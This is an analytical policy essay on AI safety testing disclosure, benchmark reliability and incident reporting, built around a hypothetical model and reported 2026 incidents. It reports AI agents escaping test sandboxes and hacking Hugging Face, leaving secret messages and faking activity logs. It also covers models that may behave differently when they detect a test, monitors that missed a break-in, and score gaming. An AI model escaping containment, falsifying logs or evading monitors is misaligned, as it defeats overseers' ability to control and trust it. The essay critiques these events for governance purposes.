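A disclosure of testing methods covers how much access the testers had to the model. Some testers can only type requests and read the answers. Others can switch off the filters, retrain the model on their own data or inspect its internal workings. A tester who can't switch off the filters may conclude that the model is harmless when a strong filter is blocking its harmful answers.

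The rule for when testing stops is easy to overlook. Suppose the report says that testers found four ways past Heron's safeguards. If they had agreed to stop at four, the number reflects only that agreement, and the useful figure is how long it took to find them. If they worked for a fixed 500 hours, the number shows how many they could find in that time. If they stopped because the launch date had arrived, while they were still finding new weaknesses every day, there are probably more.

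### What developers have reported so far

Reed and colleagues chose three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 can apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as human or automated grading. Of those 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven, which included sample questions and full details of elicitation. The counts for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another, while the Gemini report's highest count was 5 of 19. Three old reports can't show what developers do now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

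*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of gap in a much larger survey, which covered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Of the distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, so the survey is better evidence of general reporting habits than of safety testing, but those habits are bad and the missing details are easy to supply.

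Developers' safety frameworks are also vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 of them for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each from 0% to 100%, and other researchers reviewed every score. The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Much of the shortfall isn't due to immature science, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

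The part of the rating closest to testing covers how companies analyse and evaluate risk. Its median score was 17%, and its highest score, 39%, was the lowest top score of the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so no result would clearly have changed a decision. Companies also often used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development, which gives California's attorney general very little to enforce under SB 53.

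These percentages rate written commitments, so a careless company with a fluent document can outscore a careful one with a terse document. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria reward the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta was one point ahead in this study. The assessment also closed before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

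### Dangerous detail and trade secrets

Developers have two serious reasons to withhold details of their testing methods. Attackers might reuse published ways past Heron's safeguards or learn something from the test questions. A full account may also give rivals valuable information, such as the methods used to get the best performance out of a model, known as elicitation. Reed and colleagues suspect that both concerns help explain why developers report so little about elicitation.

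Redaction deals with much of the first problem. In STREAM's sample question, the developer blacks out the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced but leaves the structure of the task, so a reader can still judge how hard it is. Publishing one such question reveals far less of the test than publishing the whole set. If the detail can't be made safe to publish, STREAM would let the developer omit it without losing marks, as long as the developer shares it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about it in the report. The statement's value depends on how independent that body is.

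Confidential filing goes further, because different readers can get different versions. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the model, which needs the full details of any weakness in order to fix it. Charnock and colleagues work out what outside evaluators might receive at three levels. The lower two look like this:

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial |
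|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics included that could serve peaceful or harmful ends | Share of such material in the data; how much got past the filters |
| Set-up on release | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Settings that control its answers; non-public configurations of its tools |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the test runs, including any conflicting results | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
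| Safeguards | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and measured performance of the filters |

At the minimal level, an evaluator takes the developer's word about its own tests. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is better than no information but gives an evaluator nothing to examine. The substantial level would supply several of the items a reader needs. A third, comprehensive level adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts.

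Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the added risk with measures familiar from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. Their view that frontier developers could provide substantial information today is a judgement rather than a finding. Deeper access increases the security risk, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

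The objections apply much more to exact prompts, test questions, ways around safeguards and retraining data, which can be dangerous or valuable, than to other items. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning that Heron got 50 attempts at each of 300 questions, that its filters were off, that two virologists checked the grading and that a score above 60% would have delayed the release. A rival might infer a little about the cost of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues removed or adapted criteria that their advisers flagged as sensitive, and found that a few sentences were enough to report many of the rest well. The need for secrecy may justify blacking out parts of the forty pages, but not replacing the whole document with two paragraphs.

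## What a benchmark result can show

A table of Heron's scores would let a regulator make comparisons that the forty-page description wouldn't allow. Because a benchmark costs little to repeat, an official can run it on every developer's model and compare the results. Scores can also reveal trends that nobody could work out from safety reports, however detailed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing around April 2024.

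A number also makes a rule easy to write. If the law requires a model to refuse at least 99% of the requests on a named list, a developer whose model refuses 97% has little basis for claiming that it complied. A requirement to "test adequately" could lead to years of litigation over what counts as adequate.

Anyone who concludes that Heron is safe enough to release because it refused 97% of the requests is making at least four assumptions: that the tasks represent the danger, that the answers weren't in the training data, that the developer didn't pick the reported run from many, and that the model behaves in use as it does under test. There are good reasons to doubt each of them.

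### Tasks that miss the danger

Heron failed to refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. That would be mildly embarrassing if all 30 were about fireworks and alarming if they were about nerve agents. The score is 97% in both cases because a simple percentage counts every request equally.

Tests of dangerous knowledge have a different problem, which is that models outgrow them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the power of a question to tell the best models apart as

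φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a curve that peaks when θ equals c. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become to developers or their models, for instance because it has leaked. A question has little power if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, came close to their practical limit in about five years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because they had stopped rising. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

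Harder tests can have less accurate answer keys because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that developers have used to compare their best models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong on those 16. The 99 questions were chosen because they needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower in the rest of the exam.

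The tests that models have outgrown matter most for safety. When models failed basic biology questions, their low scores were decent evidence that they couldn't guide anyone through a difficult laboratory procedure, provided the testers had made a real effort to draw out their abilities. Once every model passes, the test no longer provides that reassurance. A high score doesn't prove that a model could give such guidance either, because answering written questions is very different from growing a virus. The test therefore stops being informative at about the time models become capable enough to worry about.

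### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. A model trained on them can repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases in models including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

How much this matters for safety depends on the kind of test. If Heron had seen the virology questions, its 41% would overstate its knowledge and the regulator would worry too much. It would be more dangerous if the developer had trained Heron on the wording of the refusal test, because the 97% would then overstate its caution.

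Training on requests similar to a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the questions themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of one model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from the same kind of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. A search for copies of the test questions could easily miss this kind of training.

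Access to that practice material was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

### The luckiest of 25

Singh and colleagues mainly object that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

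Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Say that a score has noise of 2 points, meaning that repeated tests of one model would give scores with a standard deviation of 2 points around its true level. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 25 scores lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the true level, so it is too high by

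1.97 × 2 ≈ 3.9 points.

The inflation grows quickly at first and then slows down:

| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 25 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Heron's 97% might therefore be the best score among 25 versions that each refuse about 93% of such requests. Heron would then answer about 7% of dangerous requests instead of 3%. This calculation slightly overstates the gap, because chance errors are partly correlated when versions are tested on the same fixed set of questions, which makes the best score less extreme.

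Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations also show an advantage, but its size is unclear because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

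LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on the two identical submissions overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't help LMArena much, because a company that publishes the best of many scores is taking advantage of that noise. LMArena also answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any company may submit as many private versions as capacity allows. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by people who worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the statistical argument.

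Choosing between versions is a normal part of building a model, and if the versions differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Holding back some questions for a final run also solves this problem, if the developer reports only the score from that run. Singh and colleagues would go further and forbid anyone to withdraw a score after submitting a model. Arena (2026) now requires companies to confirm in writing that they will release the same version they tested, and removes the score if they release a different one. That rule addresses switching versions after testing, but a company could still release the luckiest of 25 versions and sign the statement truthfully.

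### Tested once, used many times

Most scores come from asking each question once and averaging the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can hide. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the Google team ran 18 models on them several times.

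The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%. They could solve at least one variant in every family within four tries, so they lacked reliability rather than ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

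These figures overstate how often models fail at easy things in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about images. The questions also have nothing to do with weapons, but the distinction still applies to Heron. The regulator can't learn from an average of single tries whether Heron knows how to enhance a virus or whether the safeguards hold. For the first, it needs Heron's best performance over many attempts, and for the second, the safeguards' worst performance over many rewordings.

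Repeating the test doesn't help if the model can detect that it is a test. Test questions often look unlike real requests because they are tidy, follow a familiar format, and may describe implausible scenarios. A model that detects these differences could behave more cautiously than it does with real users, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If the model's safety training consisted mostly of test-like requests, it may have learned to be careful with requests of that kind.

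A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's research model stopped its break-in once it concluded that the company was real, so a score from that test would have overstated how reckless it was when it knew the stakes. In either case, adding questions reduces the margin of error but not the bias. A regulator could measure very precisely how Heron behaves in tests and still not know how it behaves in actual use.

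### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether a single number could serve as a limit on AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

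perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements, even though this helps competitors. He suggested that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. The limits would be commitments between companies, but a law could use the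 same numerical limits.

Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. It doesn't require anyone to write expert questions, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) observes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

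Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives an example from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, so a limit on perplexity would have treated them the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already criticised laws that assume pretraining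 is the route to more capable AI on similar grounds.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game a perplexity limit by making a model look worse than it is. They imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives that letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would spot that at once. To be less obvious, a developer might pick tokens that make up 1% of the text and have the model give each a probability of one in a billion. Since −ln(10⁻⁹) is about 21, the average loss would rise by roughly 0.2 and the perplexity by about a fifth, but the model would lose little that its users would miss.

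Larsen and colleagues conclude that the scheme needs either good faith or auditors who can read the training code and the data. Even the auditors might struggle to say what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train its model to predict several tokens at once. Companies also have no common scale yet. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of texts.

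They still support the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They expect people would notice the worst gaming and tighten the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, then use them all at once when it ended.

The two chief scientists disagree less than some of the coverage suggests. Faisal summarizes Kaplan's answer as "the brake would not work", but Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says that a complete scheme would have to mitigate its drawbacks. Pachocki had already listed four weaknesses, including gains made after pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. He did not list gaming, the weakness that creates the greatest need for a description of how the developer produced the number.

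### What a description of the test would reveal

Some of these faults would be obvious from an honest account of the testing. If Heron's developer wrote "we tested 25 versions and report the best", a reader could take about four points off the score. If the developer sorted the 30 failures by subject, the reader would know whether they involved fireworks or nerve agents. The developer could also give the worst result over repeated runs, not just the average.

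Wrong answer keys are harder to find through disclosure of testing methods. A developer could truthfully report that experts had written every question even if one official answer in six was wrong, and no one would find the errors without reading the questions.

A developer can detect only some contamination. It can give the date of the questions, say whether anyone had published them and describe how it searched the training data for copies, but it may not know about a paraphrase on some forum. Test recognition is even harder to detect. The developer can describe how realistic it made the scenarios and whether the model's outputs ever mentioned being in a test, and both facts are useful. But if the outputs gave no sign, the developer doesn't know, and so can't disclose, whether the model recognized the test.

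All of this assumes that the developer is honest. If a developer tests 25 versions and mentions only one, its report looks the same as an honest report of a single test.

### Whether the questions should stay secret

A full account of a test would include its questions, but publishing them may ruin the test. Esposito and Zhang try to resolve this by separating two kinds of transparency. In their model, a benchmark's validity B changes from one period to the next according to

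Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A,

where δ is the rate at which the benchmark wears out and A is what its owners add by renewing it. Publishing questions that are still in use raises δ, because developers and their models can learn them. Publishing the procedures raises A, because outsiders can hold the owners to account. They therefore want live questions kept secret and nearly everything else made public: who runs the benchmark, how it chooses its experts, how it checks for contamination, how difficult the questions are and when it last updated them.

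Those conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure either effect. The first is easy to believe given the ArenaHard result, but the second is less certain. Their scheme also makes it harder to find mistakes in the test, a drawback they don't address. Outside researchers found the 16 bad physics answers by reading the questions and the answer key, which they couldn't have done with a sealed test, and reported the errors to the organisers.

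Releasing part of a test gets most of the benefit of both publishing it and keeping it secret. Kelly and colleagues published a representative sample of about 20% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam and withheld the rest. Test owners can also publish questions once they retire them, and let an independent specialist check the full answer key in confidence.

It also matters whom the questions are kept secret from. Heron's developer wrote its own refusal test. Hiding the 1,000 requests from the public may keep them away from attackers and out of other companies' training data, but it doesn't stop the developer from training Heron on them. To prevent that, someone else has to write the questions and withhold them until the test. Even then, the questions may be secret only for the first test. Singh and colleagues point out that a company running its model on its own servers can collect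 every request Arena sends it, and it could collect a regulator's questions the same way. The regulator would need a contract forbidding the company to keep the questions, a copy of the model on a machine the company doesn't control, or a steady supply of new questions. New questions are expensive. Esposito and Zhang found that on micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI, the wage premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. They expect the cost of useful questions to keep rising as models improve.

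## What an incident count can show

An incident count can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, which a developer can miss however many benchmark questions it adds. Before 2026 Anthropic had tested its models for recklessness and reported mild cases, but it had never given them a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope. Some of its models met those conditions by accident in the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its checks before release.

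Anthropic then built a test that simulated the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the test really was a simulation, but it can now run a test it hadn't thought of before on every later model. Its staff needed a detailed record of the incident to build the test, and the number of incidents didn't help them.

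### From incidents to a count

An incident reaches a regulator's table only if someone notices it and someone reports it:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share reported.

Suppose a model causes 100 incidents in a year, of which its developer notices 40 and reports 20. The next year the model is safer and causes 80. With better monitoring, the developer notices 50 of them, and a stricter rule makes it report 40. The number of reported incidents has doubled, even though the true number fell by a fifth, because the share reported rose from 20% to 50%. Someone who saw only the reported count could conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

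The regulator can't correct for this without knowing the two shares, and it usually knows neither. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from zero to three in July 2026 and to four by September, although none of the four was new and the oldest dated from January.

A developer can at least test its own search by checking whether it finds incidents already known. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of catching all four, so the result is some evidence that the search works. However, Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it ran the search, which weakens this evidence.

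An incident count also depends on what is treated as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents came from seven test runs, and in four of those runs a model attacked the same organisation. In one incident, 15 real systems ran a malicious program that the model had put online. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and people generally count that attack as one incident.

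An incident count also has to be weighed against how widely a system is used. If Heron has ten times as many users as its rival, Heron's four incidents may be a better record than the rival's one. The comparison is harder if anyone can download the rival's weights, because its developer then sees little of how people use the model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues for extending reporting duties along the whole supply chain. It also warns that disclosures will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting AI incidents, and no such standards exist yet.

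### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff noticed an intruder and stopped it, and on 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models during a test. OpenAI says its security team had also spotted unusual activity, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

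The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its old test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest of which had been in its files since April. The fourth turned up in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

Other cases became public in other ways. Meta disclosed one of its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

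In September the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief on the gaps in these arrangements. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but none of those requirements brought a case to the public's attention. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found that in 2024 the existing databases of AI harms more generally relied mainly on citizens to report incidents and volunteers to enter the data.

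In late July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to containment failures, KQED cautioned that silence from Meta and others didn't mean they had none. Meta soon disclosed a containment failure too.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53. Roughly, the law requires a report only for an injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception outside a test designed to elicit it. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but the AI company's own models did the hacking in this case.

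The legal answer may also have been less clear than the officials suggested. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published an investigation of the incident, which found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deception to subvert monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception would count only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is easier to dispute.

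At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the Office of Emergency Services received no reports, it couldn't tell from that whether developers had no incidents to report, had failed to notice incidents or had ignored the law.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the company's proposal, the new duty would apply only to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not another episode in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had disclosed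 that episode one day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

### What years without a catastrophe can prove

Even if developers noticed and reported everything, catastrophes would be too rare to count. Let p be the chance that one frontier model causes a catastrophe in one year, and let n be the number of model-years observed so far, where a model-year is one model in use for a year. If the risk is the same each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at all is

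(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest risk that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in a given number of model-years, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk per model is about three divided by that number. Thirty model-years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 10% a year (9.5% without the approximation), and would not rule out a critic's estimate of 9%. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year, the industry would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years with 20 frontier models in use at any time.

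In practice, the evidence is weaker than these assumptions imply. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models may share a flaw, and 30 model-years may provide much less evidence than 30 separate trials. Each generation is also more capable than the last, so several years without a catastrophe from models that couldn't have caused one reveal little about a model that could.

An incident count can refute a claim of safety more easily than it can confirm one. If a developer put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per model-year, the chance of one occurring within the first 30 model-years would be about 0.3%. If one did occur in that time, either the developer was very unlucky or the claim was wrong.

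Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but the counts still give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. If Heron's four incidents occurred independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one to ten per six months. A rival with the same amount of use might have had nine. If the two models were equally safe, 13 incidents would split at least that unevenly between them about 27% of the time, so ranking them by their counts would rely heavily on chance.

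### Why near misses help

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail on the same occasion, and each fails independently one time in ten. Over 1,000 occasions, the first safeguard will fail about 100 times, the first two will fail together about ten times, and all three will fail together about once. A regulator that hears about near misses can therefore learn much earlier that the safeguards are unreliable, instead of waiting to learn from a single catastrophe.

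Safeguards don't always fail independently, though. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught break-ins by its models. They would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model mistook its environment for a simulation and its reasoning led the monitors to make the same mistake. A regulator that multiplied the model's failure rate by the monitors' would have underestimated the chance of both failing. Reports of near misses can help regulators detect this dependence if they describe why each safeguard failed.

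Sometimes an incident and a near miss differ only by luck. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. When the company re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the runs. The original outcome looked like good judgement but may have been luck. A rule that covers only completed harm makes the official record depend on this kind of luck.

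Near misses are also harder to detect than incidents that cause harm. When a model nearly carries out an attack, there is no victim, such as a company that lost data, who might complain. Incident counts will rarely include near misses unless the developer keeps its logs and searches for them.

### The refinery with improving injury rates

More data helps only if it concerns the relevant hazard. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent 11-member panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, which examined safety at all five of the company's American refineries.

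The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and failing equipment, can cause a fire or an explosion and kill many people at once. BP had significantly improved personal safety, but it mistook its falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

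According to the panel, BP's reliance on this data, together with a poor understanding of process safety, gave it false confidence. The panel accepted that workers were having fewer accidents, but the precautions that prevent falls don't stop a pipe from corroding. Its report is good evidence that BP misread its figures. However, the panel's charter barred it from trying to establish why the refinery had exploded, so the report is much weaker evidence that the misreading caused the disaster.

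An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Most entries in a log like Heron's would concern frequent, limited harms, such as bad medical advice or a leaked email. The developer might halve them by training Heron to answer medical questions better and handle email more carefully. That would be worth doing, but the lower count would be almost no evidence about whether Heron could escape from a test environment or help someone build a weapon, because those failures have different causes.

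The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety. The panel's findings suggest some possible indicators. BP had internal standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and investigating near misses, but its management system didn't ensure that the refineries met them on time. The number of overdue inspections is a better indicator of explosion risk than the number of sprained ankles. For Heron, a comparable figure might be how many test machines had unapproved internet access, or how many hours its monitoring was down.

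The panel also warned that time without an accident can make people complacent. They forget how the safety systems were meant to work and stop treating small deviations as a problem, which can weaken the precautions that had prevented accidents.

### A number or an investigation

California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If so, the state has little more than a count. Eighty brief escapes that did no damage would call for a different response than eighty attempts to break into other companies.

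An investigation can overturn the explanation for incidents even when the count hardly changes. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It then studied the transcripts and re-ran parts of them with altered evidence. By then the count had risen only to four, but Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The first explanation calls for disconnecting the test machines from the internet, while the second also calls for changes in training.

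Investigations also have limits, especially when the company under investigation sets the terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. They could therefore report a good deal about the agents' behavior but little about OpenAI's conduct.

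Outsiders can learn even less from California's reporting system, which keeps reports confidential. Even legislators and the governor may see them only after what companies call trade secrets are removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

### What GovAI recommends

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would extend developers' reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, they would probably have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the post to GitHub.

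Two other ideas would make it easier to find out what happened. Regulators would specify what data developers must preserve, and would require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to their source. The 2026 cases support both. Anthropic could find a break-in from January only because it still had the transcripts, and Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before anyone had identified whose agent it was. Preserving logs won't be enough if agents can fake them, as OpenAI's did.

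GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had done so, and other developers would learn the lessons. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

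The remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which are legal protections for developers that report early and candidly.

One objection to requiring reports of near misses is the burden. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and ended with the same four incidents. If developers had to report every suspicious transcript, no agency could read them all. The rule would need a sensible definition of a near miss, and officials would need a way to sort the reports, which Singer and colleagues list among the choices California still has to make.

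The objection is otherwise weak for large developers. A company with revenue above $500 million can write a page about each of 80 episodes. A full investigation costs much more, but GovAI would reserve those for serious cases. The objection is stronger for a small company, or for a hospital that runs someone else's model. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a candid report may give a prosecutor or a plaintiff evidence for a case. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own statement about losing control of its agents, and that the attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A lawyer at another company who read the complaint might reasonably advise saying less. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives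 some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting.

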